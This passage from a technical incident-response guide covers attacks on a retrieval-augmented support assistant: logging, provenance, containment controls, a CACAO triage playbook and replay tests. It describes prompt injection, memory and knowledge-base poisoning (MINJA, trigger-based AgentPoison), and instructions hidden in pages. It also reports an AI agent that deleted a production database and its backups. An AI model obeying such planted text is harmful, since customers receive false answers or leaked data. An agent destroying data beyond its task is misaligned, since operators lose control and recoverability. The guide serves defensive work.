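| `identity` | Which person or program made the request? |
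| `prompt_text` | Did the user type the injected instruction, or did it come from elsewhere? |
| `completion_text` | What did the assistant tell the customer, and did it reveal anyone's data? |
| `model_name/version` | Did the behaviour change because of an attack or because of a new model? |
| `token_usage` | Did one account obtain far more text than an ordinary customer would? |
| `retrieved_docs` | Which document contained the false sentence, and who else received it? |
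| `tool_calls` | Did the assistant send the email, or only write that it had? |
| `trace_id/session_id` | Which searches and tool calls belong to this answer? |

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The remaining three fields are response time, the model's confidence, and drift (a gradual change in inputs or outputs). These three are more useful for noticing a problem than for explaining it.

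For `prompt_text`, the log needs either the model's whole input or enough version numbers and identifiers to rebuild it. If the application saves only the customer's message, the investigator can't see the system prompt, memory or tool results that reached the model with it. CoSAI also recommends keeping the request's other parameters and the raw output, because outputs vary between runs.

An AI agent often acts for a user through its own account, so `identity` should name both the user and that account. For each tool call, the log should include the arguments, the result and the credential used. It should also include calls the software refused, since these can show what an attacker was trying to do through an injection.

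### Extra records for poisoned documents and memory

The name of a retrieved document is not enough in a poisoning case. The wiki's warranty page may have twenty chunks, of which one is false, and somebody may have edited it since the assistant answered. The log should therefore contain each chunk's identifier and a hash of its text. An entry for the ninety-year warranty answer could look like this:

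```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-12-03T14:07:22.418Z",
  "trace_id": "tr-58213",
  "session_id": "se-9047",
  "identity": {
    "user": "customer-3381",
    "service_account": "support-assistant"
  },
  "model_name": "example-model",
  "model_version": "2026-11-09",
  "system_prompt_version": "v41",
  "prompt_text": "How long is the warranty on my kettle?",
  "retrieved_docs": [
    {
      "chunk_id": "wiki-warranty-03",
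      "sha256": "9f2c4e7ab1d03568c7e94f1a20bd6835e1f7c09a4b6d2e83570a1c9be4d8f362",
      "similarity": 0.91
    }
  ],
  "memory_entries": ["mem-2206"],
  "tool_calls": [],
  "completion_text": "Your kettle has a ninety-year warranty.",
  "token_usage": { "input": 1874, "output": 11 }
}
```

An investigator can compute the hash of the current chunk and compare it with the logged one. If they differ, the text has changed since the system gave the answer. Searching the log for the old hash then finds every other answer that used the same text. The hash does not contain the text, so the company also has to keep old versions of its chunks. Changing one letter produces a completely different hash, so finding slightly reworded copies takes a search by text or by similarity.

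Each chunk also needs a provenance record, which states where it came from:

- the source document, its version and its address
- the account that last edited it, and the time of the edit
- the time at which the indexing program added the chunk
- the version of the embedding model
- the person who approved the document, if the company requires approval

The two times can differ by days, and customers were at risk only after the second. If an attacker used a stolen password, the provenance record shows the account's owner, not the attacker. The record for a retailer's web page may contain only an address and the time of the visit. The company should therefore save the page as the program read it, because the attacker can remove the hidden text later.

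The system should log every addition, change and deletion in memory, with the old and new text and the trace identifier of the conversation that caused it. That conversation may belong to someone other than the victim. In one of CoSAI's examples of MINJA, a person with no special access asks a shopping assistant ordinary-looking questions that cause it to save biased product advice, which it later gives to other shoppers. A log with only the affected customer's name would not lead an investigator to the attacker.

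The assistant's credentials must not allow it to change any of these logs. Investigators should handle the logs with care, because a log of an injection contains the injected text. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools that analyse evidence, and suggests running such tools in isolation.

### Backups, retention and privacy

The company needs dated copies of its documents, vector index, memory store, system prompt and configuration. The configuration includes search settings, filters, tool permissions and the versions of the embedding model and language model. Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, so a restored index works only with the model that made it. A company that uses a hosted language model usually cannot copy it, but can record its version and ask the provider how long that version will remain available.

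The assistant should not have access to backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026, an AI agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. No attacker was involved, but one could exploit the same permissions through an injected instruction.

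Poison can lie unnoticed until somebody asks the right question, and every copy made in the meantime contains it. Suppose the poison entered *d* days before its discovery and the company makes a copy every *s* days. The company is sure to have a clean copy only if it keeps copies for at least *R* days, where

*R* ≥ *d* + *s*

There is little evidence on *d* for RAG systems, but other security incidents give a rough indication. The security executive Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, cites cases that went unnoticed or unreported for 72 days, 84 days and about four months. Thirty daily copies would not have gone back far enough in any of these cases, but weekly copies kept for six months would have. A company could keep daily copies for a month, weekly copies for six months and monthly copies for a year, which is about 68 copies at most,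 compared with 365 for a year of daily copies.

Restoring an old index also removes every legitimate edit made since it was saved. If the team has found the poisoned content, it may be better to delete that content and use the old copy for comparison. The playbook should tell the team to suspend automatic deletion as soon as an incident opens, so that the last clean copy does not expire during the investigation.

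Memorandum M-26-14, a US government rule from May 2026, is a useful guide to how long to keep logs. It requires federal agencies to keep security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage* explains that analysts use searchable logs to trace an attack to its start, and older, retrievable logs to recheck past activity when a new warning sign emerges. The rule does not apply to a kettle manufacturer, but six months of logs would cover Parnes's three cases.

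Keeping prompts that long puts customers' privacy at risk. They type in names, addresses and sometimes medical details, and anyone who breaks into the log store gets all of it. CoSAI recommends applying privacy controls to prompt logs and setting retention periods when the system is designed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises lawyers to reconcile evidence retention with privacy duties before an incident.

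One compromise is to keep the full text for six months, encrypted and open only to named investigators, and to keep the identifiers, times, hashes and token counts for a year. After six months, the team could still find which answers used a poisoned chunk but could no longer search conversations for an injected sentence. Masking personal details before storage reduces the harm from a stolen log, but may also hide whose data an attack exposed. Replacing each name with a consistent code, and storing the key separately, preserves some of that information for investigators.

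### Permissions and baselines

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports advice given in September 2026 by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise companies that run or are building AI agents to have the software apply each user's permissions during retrieval. The application passes the user's identity to the search, which discards every chunk the user could not open in the normal interface, so only the remaining chunks reach the model.

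Filtering documents by access list at retrieval is a stronger control than putting the unpublished repair manual into the model's input and telling the model not to reveal it, because an injection can override that instruction. Filtering also makes an investigation easier, because it limits which documents a session could have leaked. It works only if each chunk has an up-to-date copy of its document's access list. It does not protect against a false warranty page that everyone may read.

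Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on normal behaviour before tuning detection rules, starting with the riskiest AI agents. Rules made for human users can flag normal agent behaviour, since an agent may start many processes at once as part of its job. One weakness of this plan, according to Help Net Security, is that the riskiest agents keep running during that month. An attack already under way could also be recorded in the baseline as normal behaviour. The baseline may also miss seasonal changes, so a kettle manufacturer that collects data in October would probably get false alarms in December.

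Fixed limits can work from the first day. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider the most important to be a default-deny rule for tools, where a separate program checks each call and refuses any the company has not explicitly allowed. They also warn against letting one AI agent combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An assistant that reads customer records and retailers' pages and can send email has all three. Moving the email tool to a separate component that never reads those pages would reduce the risk, as long as the assistant cannot freely tell that component what to send.

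### Containment controls to build and test

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that companies which cannot see the extent of an AI incident may shut down far more than necessary. Controls that disable only part of a system help to avoid this. CoSAI's sample division of roles makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, while engineers do the work, consult the lawyers and inform the communications staff. This process is too slow for a control that affects only one session. The last column below gives a suggested division in which the on-call analyst may use controls that are reversible and cause little disruption without anyone else's approval.

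| Control | What it stops | Cost to users | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a session or account | Further messages from that user | One person loses access, possibly a victim | On-call analyst |
| Disable a source | Retrieval of a document, or of a whole website or wiki | Poorer answers on that subject, or none | Analyst for one document; knowledge-base owner for a whole source |
| Freeze ingestion | New or changed documents entering the index | Answers go out of date, for instance on prices | Analyst or knowledge-base owner |
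| Make memory read-only | New false entries | The assistant forgets new preferences | On-call analyst |
| Switch off tools | Emails, refunds and other actions | Staff have to do these tasks | On-call analyst |
| Block outbound links and images | Data leaving inside a web address | No product photos or links to manuals | On-call analyst |
| Revoke credentials | Further use of the assistant's access rights | Every service that shares the credential stops | IT operations, at the analyst's request |
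| Answer without retrieval | All poisoned documents | No company-specific answers, and the model may invent some | Incident commander, with the product owner |

Several of these controls are only partial protections. Freezing ingestion leaves poisoned content already in the index. Making memory read-only still lets the assistant read old entries, so the company also needs a switch to disable memory reads. With retrieval turned off, the assistant may still have its memory and tools, and it may guess when asked about the warranty. A fixed message that refers customers to a person is safer for warranty questions.

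The block on images matters because a browser loads an image without a click. If an injection makes the assistant include an image whose address contains private text, the browser sends that text to the attacker's server. An ordinary link sends the text when somebody clicks it or software previews it.

The surrounding software, not a line in the system prompt, has to enforce every control. The team should test how long each control takes to work and look for ways around it. For example, a disabled page may remain in a cache of earlier answers, and some login tokens stay valid until they expire. The team should also test reversing each control, because an analyst who doubts that it is reversible will hesitate to use it. A playbook can then call each control through an `http-api` command, and its `impact` score should reflect the downside listed in the third column.

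CoSAI's list of containment measures includes resetting memory and purging conversation histories. Both can destroy evidence, although the same framework recommends making forensic copies first. Making memory read-only is a better first step. CoSAI also suggests lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. This may make answers more predictable, but it could also make an injection that usually works succeed more consistently.

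Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend a broader response in which the system revokes credentials, suspends sessions, blocks outgoing traffic, disables tools, freezes the AI agent's state, restricts data and increases logging, all at once. Automatic "circuit breakers" would suspend an agent that crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person. This suits an agent that is sending out customer records but would be excessive for one false warranty answer. An attacker who learned the limit could also trigger the breaker on purpose to stop the service.

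### What only the model's provider can do

A company that rents its language model controls the prompts, documents, memory, tools and application logs, while the provider controls the model and its servers. Only the provider can retrain the model, repair a fault in the hosted service, restore a withdrawn version for testing or share its internal records. In a model extraction case, the provider may also be the only party that can see the same attacker querying several customers' applications. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines must do most of this work itself.

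CoSAI divides the duties similarly. Providers are responsible for the model's robustness, its built-in safeguards and the security of its servers, while customers control prompts and context, filter in the application, and detect incidents. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues that a provider's assurances do not relieve its customers of responsibility. Microsoft sells AI services and benefits from this argument, but a RAG operator has little choice about taking responsibility, because the provider may never see who edited a wiki page.

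Participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that vendors may hold both the records and the means of repair. ExecutiveGov reports that they called for contracts with audit rights, incident notification and commitments on evidence. A RAG operator could also ask for an emergency contact, advance notice of model changes and the provider's log retention period. There is no settled standard to copy, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to MeriTalk, NIST may extend its log-management guide, SP 800-92, to cover provenance and forensic evidence from AI systems.

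### The US agencies' ten practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that exceed their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Its definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection.

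Much of the advice still helps against an outside attacker, because the same logs and switches work in both cases. The details of practices 3 to 10 below come from National Law Review's summary.

| Practice | Examples of the advice | Use for an attacked RAG system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Minimal access rights, a list of permitted network addresses, ways to stop an AI agent quickly | Applies directly |
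| 2. Staff readiness | Severity scores, drills, a channel for outside reports | Applies; customers may notice a false answer first |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, the host and the network; plant "canaries" | Applies; a canary could be a document that no genuine question should retrieve |
| 4. Protecting the monitors | Keep AI agents away from logs; attack the monitors as a test | Applies, since logged text may contain injections |
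| 5. Evidence | Time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs; model weights; refused tool calls | Applies, with the index and memory usually replacing the weights |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs, revoke credentials, rebuild systems | Applies, but smaller controls may be enough |
| 7. Recovery | Rebuild from verified copies; replay the incident | Applies, except for the advice on resuming training |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify them and share timelines | Applies |
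| 9. Government | Meet legal duties; report control incidents voluntarily | Legal duties apply; the voluntary scheme mostly does not |
| 10. Public information | Share details where appropriate | Optional, but useful to other operators |

The agencies also recommend a shutdown policy for when monitoring fails or somebody tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A RAG operator could apply this policy only to tools, so that if the log of tool calls stops, the assistant keeps answering questions but cannot send emails until the log works again.

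Parnes, chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga, argues that the practices serve victims poorly because they exclude prompt injection and do not call for the identity and access-token logs that a victim needs to trace what an intruder did. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the document's own definition does exclude prompt injection. The omission of these logs is also a practical gap, because Practice 6 includes revoking the credentials that an AI agent accessed, and a victim cannot do this reliably without a record of which credentials were used and where.

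The objection is less accurate about the document's purpose. The agencies wrote it mainly for developers and testers, and they do ask these readers to notify other organisations whose systems an AI agent compromised and to accept reports from those organisations. Companies that adopt AI agents have separate guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released on 1 May. A RAG operator can use most of the ten practices, but has to add the identity logs, chunk provenance and memory records itself.

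## Triage: identifying the attack, keeping evidence and meeting reporting deadlines

When an alert comes in, the team rarely knows which attack it is dealing with, or whether there is one. The cause of a complaint about a ninety-year warranty could be a poisoned wiki page, a false memory entry or an ordinary model mistake, and each needs a different repair. The team therefore needs a first playbook that it can run on any alert. Responders use it to stop an active leak, save the evidence and find the cause, then move to the playbook for that attack.

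### The first playbook

This version is for the kettle manufacturer. People carry out all of its commands, so it needs no connection to the assistant.

```json
{
  "type": "playbook",
  "spec_version": "cacao-2.0",
  "id": "playbook--2d9f4c71-8e06-4b3a-a7d5-61c0f8b29e34",
  "name": "Triage an alert about the assistant",
  "playbook_types": ["investigation", "mitigation"],
  "playbook_activities": ["preserve-evidence", "eliminate-risk", "identify-indicators", "analyze-collected-data", "deliver-content"],
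  "created_by": "identity--b25e90d7-c834-4f1a-8d63-47fa1e0b9c52",
  "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "playbook_variables": {
    "__case_id__": { "type": "string", "external": true },
    "__data_leaving__": { "type": "string", "value": "unknown" },
    "__cause__": { "type": "string", "value": "unknown" }
  },
  "agent_definitions": {
    "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413": {
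      "type": "group",
      "name": "Security operations centre"
    },
    "individual--4a7c92e5-b03f-4d18-9e6a-f5c1d0837b2e": {
      "type": "individual",
      "name": "Incident commander"
    }
  },
  "workflow_start": "start--a60b3e9d-4f17-4c28-b8e1-95d72f0c6a43",
  "workflow_exception": "action--f9a2076d-4ec8-4b51-a60e-35d1c8b7f0e9",
  "workflow": {
    "start--a60b3e9d-4f17-4c28-b8e1-95d72f0c6a43": {
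      "type": "start",
      "on_completion": "action--53e8d1f7-0c9a-4b62-9f3e-b7a4206d8c15"
    },
    "action--53e8d1f7-0c9a-4b62-9f3e-b7a4206d8c15": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Open the case",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Record the time, suspend automatic deletion and alert the duty lawyer. Is private data leaving now? Answer yes, no or unknown.",
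          "playbook_activity": "preserve-evidence"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "out_args": ["__data_leaving__"],
      "timeout": 900000,
      "on_success": "if-condition--c91f6a08-7b5d-4e34-8a20-3fd6e1975bc2",
      "on_failure": "if-condition--c91f6a08-7b5d-4e34-8a20-3fd6e1975bc2"
    },
    "if-condition--c91f6a08-7b5d-4e34-8a20-3fd6e1975bc2": {
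      "type": "if-condition",
      "name": "Could data be leaving?",
      "condition": "__data_leaving__:value != 'no'",
      "on_true": "action--0e7d42b9-f385-4a1c-b6f0-8c295ea7d163",
      "on_completion": "action--86c0f7e4-1a9b-4d53-a2e8-e05b7d314f96"
    },
    "action--0e7d42b9-f385-4a1c-b6f0-8c295ea7d163": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Stop the leak",
      "commands": [
        {
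          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Switch off tools, outbound links and images. Block the session if it is receiving private data. Write down each change and its time.",
          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "timeout": 900000,
      "on_completion": "end--d4a815c3-62fe-4b97-9e0d-1f73b06ca852"
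    },
    "end--d4a815c3-62fe-4b97-9e0d-1f73b06ca852": { "type": "end" },
    "action--86c0f7e4-1a9b-4d53-a2e8-e05b7d314f96": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Copy the evidence",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Copy the session, outside content, memory, index, prompts, settings and traces. Delete and reset nothing.",
          "playbook_activity": "preserve-evidence"
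        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "timeout": 7200000,
      "on_completion": "action--3b72e5a1-d80f-4c46-8b9d-704fc6e1293a"
    },
    "action--3b72e5a1-d80f-4c46-8b9d-704fc6e1293a": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Identify the cause",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Compare the symptoms, read the logs and run a replay test. Answer prompt_injection, knowledge_base, memory, extraction, ordinary_error or unknown.",
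          "playbook_activity": "identify-indicators"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "out_args": ["__cause__"],
      "timeout": 14400000,
      "on_success": "switch-condition--f15d09c8-a3e7-4b20-9c64-28b7e0da5f31",
      "on_failure": "switch-condition--f15d09c8-a3e7-4b20-9c64-28b7e0da5f31"
    },
    "switch-condition--f15d09c8-a3e7-4b20-9c64-28b7e0da5f31": {
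      "type": "switch-condition",
      "name": "Call the right playbook",
      "switch": "__cause__:value",
      "cases": {
        "prompt_injection": "playbook-action--6a4e9f03-5bd2-4871-b0c7-c38f12e7d594",
        "knowledge_base": "playbook-action--d83b1c50-e7f6-4294-a95b-1e60d4c8f7a2",
        "memory": "playbook-action--08f5a7e2-c46d-4b19-8e72-f4b93d016ca5",
        "extraction": "playbook-action--95c7e0b4-1d3f-4a82-b6e9-a2078fd5c31e",
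        "ordinary_error": "action--e26f8d05-b97c-4143-9a5e-0d84c1f7b6e3",
        "default": "action--1fd4c6a9-782e-4b0f-a3d1-69e5b07c8f24"
      },
      "on_completion": "action--cb50e8f6-29a7-4d1e-8f43-d7a6910b3ec2"
    },
    "playbook-action--6a4e9f03-5bd2-4871-b0c7-c38f12e7d594": {
      "type": "playbook-action",
      "name": "Respond to prompt injection",
      "playbook_id": "playbook--e4b7190c-5a2d-4f68-9c31-d07b8e2f46a5",
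      "in_args": ["__case_id__"],
      "timeout": 604800000,
      "on_completion": "end--af702d6b-9c14-4e85-8d3f-06e9b5c17a28"
    },
    "end--af702d6b-9c14-4e85-8d3f-06e9b5c17a28": { "type": "end" },
    "playbook-action--d83b1c50-e7f6-4294-a95b-1e60d4c8f7a2": {
      "type": "playbook-action",
      "name": "Respond to a poisoned knowledge base",
      "playbook_id": "playbook--7c08d5f2-b961-4e3a-8f47-2a9e61c0b3d8",
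      "in_args": ["__case_id__"],
      "timeout": 604800000,
      "on_completion": "end--41e6c9d7-0b8a-4f53-b17e-9ad2f805c36b"
    },
    "end--41e6c9d7-0b8a-4f53-b17e-9ad2f805c36b": { "type": "end" },
    "playbook-action--08f5a7e2-c46d-4b19-8e72-f4b93d016ca5": {
      "type": "playbook-action",
      "name": "Respond to poisoned memory",
      "playbook_id": "playbook--19f3a6be-20d7-4c85-b50e-8d64f7a1c92b",
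      "in_args": ["__case_id__"],
      "timeout": 604800000,
      "on_completion": "end--bc2d70f4-3e95-4a68-9b01-57c8e6ad1f43"
    },
    "end--bc2d70f4-3e95-4a68-9b01-57c8e6ad1f43": { "type": "end" },
    "playbook-action--95c7e0b4-1d3f-4a82-b6e9-a2078fd5c31e": {
      "type": "playbook-action",
      "name": "Respond to extraction",
      "playbook_id": "playbook--b86e2d41-f7c3-4a09-a2d8-5e10c94b7f36",
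      "in_args": ["__case_id__"],
      "timeout": 604800000,
      "on_completion": "end--7f0a4b8e-d6c1-4935-a8f2-e31b59d7c064"
    },
    "end--7f0a4b8e-d6c1-4935-a8f2-e31b59d7c064": { "type": "end" },
    "action--e26f8d05-b97c-4143-9a5e-0d84c1f7b6e3": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Pass on an ordinary error",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Send the logs to the product team and record why this was not an attack.",
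          "playbook_activity": "deliver-content"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "on_completion": "end--5c9be173-0fa4-4d26-8c70-b8e4f62d9a15"
    },
    "end--5c9be173-0fa4-4d26-8c70-b8e4f62d9a15": { "type": "end" },
    "action--1fd4c6a9-782e-4b0f-a3d1-69e5b07c8f24": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Take over an unexplained case",
      "commands": [
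        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Decide which controls stay on and who continues the investigation.",
          "playbook_activity": "analyze-collected-data"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "individual--4a7c92e5-b03f-4d18-9e6a-f5c1d0837b2e",
      "on_completion": "end--a83e07f1-c5d9-4b62-b4f8-2c7016ea9d5b"
    },
    "end--a83e07f1-c5d9-4b62-b4f8-2c7016ea9d5b": { "type": "end" },
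    "action--cb50e8f6-29a7-4d1e-8f43-d7a6910b3ec2": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Look for a second attack",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Check whether the case involves another attack. If so, run this playbook again for it.",
          "playbook_activity": "analyze-collected-data"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
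      "on_completion": "end--62b9d4e0-f71c-4a38-9e5d-84c0a7f3b1e6"
    },
    "end--62b9d4e0-f71c-4a38-9e5d-84c0a7f3b1e6": { "type": "end" },
    "action--f9a2076d-4ec8-4b51-a60e-35d1c8b7f0e9": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Take over after a failed step",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Find out which step failed and direct the response by hand.",
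          "playbook_activity": "analyze-collected-data"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "individual--4a7c92e5-b03f-4d18-9e6a-f5c1d0837b2e",
      "on_completion": "end--0d67f3b5-a12e-4c94-b83a-ef50c9d2681c"
    },
    "end--0d67f3b5-a12e-4c94-b83a-ef50c9d2681c": { "type": "end" }
  }
}
```

If nobody answers the opening question within 15 minutes, the team continues as if the answer were yes. Switching off tools and links is reversible, so a false alarm does little harm. If the team cannot copy the evidence within two hours, it hands the workflow to the incident commander, because the playbooks for specific attacks involve deletions and should not start without copies.

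The four `playbook-action` steps each run another playbook, which uses the CACAO agents and targets defined in its own file. The `in_args` property passes the case number to the called playbook, which should define a variable with the same name. Jordan and Thomson advise using a `playbook_id` that makes sense on the local system, so another company would replace these four identifiers with those of its own playbooks. The optional `playbook_version` property selects a specific version by its `modified` timestamp. Without it, the software runs the latest version it has, even if that version contains untested changes.

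The specification's example of this step is a poor template. It allows one minute for the entire called playbook, whereas the steps above allow seven days. It also lists the variable names without quotation marks, which is not valid JSON.

A switch chooses only one branch, but attacks can be combined. If a planted document has also created false memory entries, the analyst should answer `knowledge_base` so the team removes the document first. The step after the switch then sends the team back to deal with the memory entries.

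### From symptom to likely cause

How far the problem spreads and how long it lasts can help responders work out where the attacker's text is. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, classifies attacks by where they persist, such as the session, the index or the memory. The classification comes from published research and does not show how often each attack happens, so the table below only suggests where to look first.

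| Symptom | Likely cause | First check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session misbehaves | Direct or indirect prompt injection | Look for instructions in the model's full input | A one-off model error |
| Many users get the same wrong answer on one subject | Knowledge-base poisoning | Find the chunk that the answers have in common | An outdated document |
| One user's odd results persist across sessions | Memory poisoning | Read the memory entries that the system loaded | A preference the user set and forgot |
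| Everyone in one shared chat gets odd replies | An injection earlier in that chat | Read the older messages | A joke between colleagues |
| Answers change on every subject at once | An altered system prompt or setting | Compare the configuration with the last approved version | A new model version |
| The assistant acts without a request | Prompt injection | Trace the tool call back to the input before it | A misunderstood question |
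| Query volume or coverage is abnormal | Model or knowledge-base extraction | Group the queries by account and subject | A customer's automated test |

Coverage is the share of the knowledge base that an account's questions have reached:

coverage = distinct chunks retrieved for the account / all chunks in the index

If the kettle manufacturer has 2,000 chunks, a customer with a leaking kettle might reach 10 of them, or 0.5%. An account that has reached 1,400, or 70%, probably has some other purpose. It may have reached them slowly enough to stay under every hourly query limit. High volume with low coverage has other possible causes. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, includes floods of queries meant only to run up the victim's bill.

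An analyst who relies on the table can mistake an attack on shared memory for a poisoned knowledge base. MINJA, for example, reached many shoppers through one assistant's memory. When many users get the same wrong answer and no retrieved chunk contains it, the next place to search is the memory.

### Saving the evidence

A practical rule is to make forensic copies of everything before any action that deletes, resets or overwrites something. Blocking a session, switching off tools and excluding a document from retrieval can come before copying, provided that the software hides the document and does not erase it. This rule is more practical than the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)'s advice to make copies before containment, which, taken literally, would leave the assistant giving false answers while a large index is copied.

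The team should begin with whatever could disappear soonest:

| Order | What to copy | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The affected session, with its tool results | Somebody closes or resets it |
| 2 | Web pages, emails and files the assistant read | The attacker edits them |
| 3 | Memory and its change history | An analyst deletes the false entry |
| 4 | The vector index and source documents | A scheduled job rebuilds the index |
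| 5 | System prompt, settings and model version | An engineer makes an emergency change |
| 6 | Traces and access logs | They reach their deletion date |

If an index changes while somebody is copying it, the copy may mix data from different moments. Freezing ingestion and making memory read-only before copying prevents this. For each copy, the team records a hash, the time and the name of the person who made it, so it can later show that nobody altered the copy.

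If data is still leaking, the team should stop the leak before copying evidence. It should use the control that changes the least, such as blocking outbound links instead of resetting the memory. Blocking the leak may end the session, but that loss is acceptable if another customer's address would otherwise go out every few seconds.

Analysts need to read the raw text as well as the page a visitor would see. MITRE lists several ways to hide instructions, including tiny letters, text in the same colour as the background, hidden parts of a web page and image metadata. It also describes a document that contains a fake second document with its own title and author. The model may treat the fake as a separate source, but an analyst who searches the index for its title will find no document to delete.

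### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

Raunak and Cihon classify hallucinations, in which a model invents something, as malfunctions, not attacks. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to find out where the false statement came from and whether somebody had the right to put it there.

| What the logs contain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The retrieved text gives two years, the answer gives ninety, and nothing else in the input mentions ninety | Model error |
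| The search missed the warranty page, and the model guessed | Retrieval fault |
| The page gives ninety years, and the employee who edited it confirms a typing error | Document error |
| The page gives ninety years, and the owner of the account did not make the edit | Knowledge-base poisoning |
| The input contains instructions to the assistant that neither the user nor the operator wrote | Indirect prompt injection |

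The analyst should phone the employee or speak to her in person, since an intruder who controls her account can answer her messages. The assistant's explanation is weak evidence because the assistant may invent a reason, and MITRE notes that attackers can manipulate the citations in an answer. The retrieval log is a better record of which documents the system used.

When the team can't tell whether a case is an attack, it can treat the case as one until it knows who added the text. It needs the same evidence either way, and a mistaken suspicion does little harm.

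### The replay test

A replay test checks whether a suspicious chunk in the input caused the bad answer by running the logged request many times with the chunk and many times without it. The team builds an isolated copy of the system from the saved evidence and replaces its tools with stand-ins that record each call but send nothing. Before starting, the team writes down what counts as misbehaviour, for instance any answer that gives a warranty period other than two years.

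Suppose the assistant misbehaves in 18 of 20 runs with the suspect chunk and in 0 of 20 without it. If the chunk made no difference, the 18 failures would be scattered at random over the 40 runs. The probability that all of them would fall among the 20 runs with the chunk is

*P* = C(20, 18) × C(20, 0) / C(40, 18) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁹

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Chance is thus a very poor explanation, and 40 runs are plenty. Other results are harder to read:

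| With the chunk | Without it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | The chunk causes the behaviour |
| 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | Something else is sufficient to cause it, perhaps a second copy or a memory entry |
| 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Inconclusive: chance alone would do this about a quarter of the time |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | The team has not reproduced the incident, and may be missing one of its conditions |

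Removing a chunk also changes the rest of the input, because the search fills the gap with the next most similar chunk. If that is another planted copy, the assistant will keep misbehaving and the original chunk will appear harmless. A third set of runs avoids this by putting a corrected version of the chunk in the same place.

The request must keep the victim's exact words, because an attack such as AgentPoison depends on a trigger phrase. CoSAI reports that AgentPoison's planted records succeeded end to end in at least 63% of attempts, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 1% at most. A MINJA record can likewise depend on one patient or product number. An analyst who edits the question may remove the trigger and conclude that nothing is wrong.

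The replay test works for injections and poisoned content but not for extraction, where the answers may be correct and the evidence is in the pattern of questions.

### How many clean runs before reopening

The same test later helps to decide when the service can reopen, but this takes many more runs. Zero failures in 20 is convincing as half of a comparison. On its own, it is compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result does not rule out with 95% confidence:

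(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The right number of test runs depends on the traffic and the potential harm. If customers ask 5,000 warranty questions a month, a 1% rate means 50 false answers a month. The manufacturer might accept that risk for a few days of close monitoring, but it should not if the assistant could email somebody's order history to a stranger. Removing the assistant's permission to send such emails would protect customers better than any number of test runs.

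The bound applies only to the request the team tested, because another customer's wording may retrieve other chunks. The team can spread 300 runs over 30 versions of the question, but it then learns only the average failure rate, and one version could still fail much more often than the others.

The runs also have to be independent. If the application stores its first answer and returns it 299 times, those results count as only one run. The same is true if settings force the model to give identical output each time.

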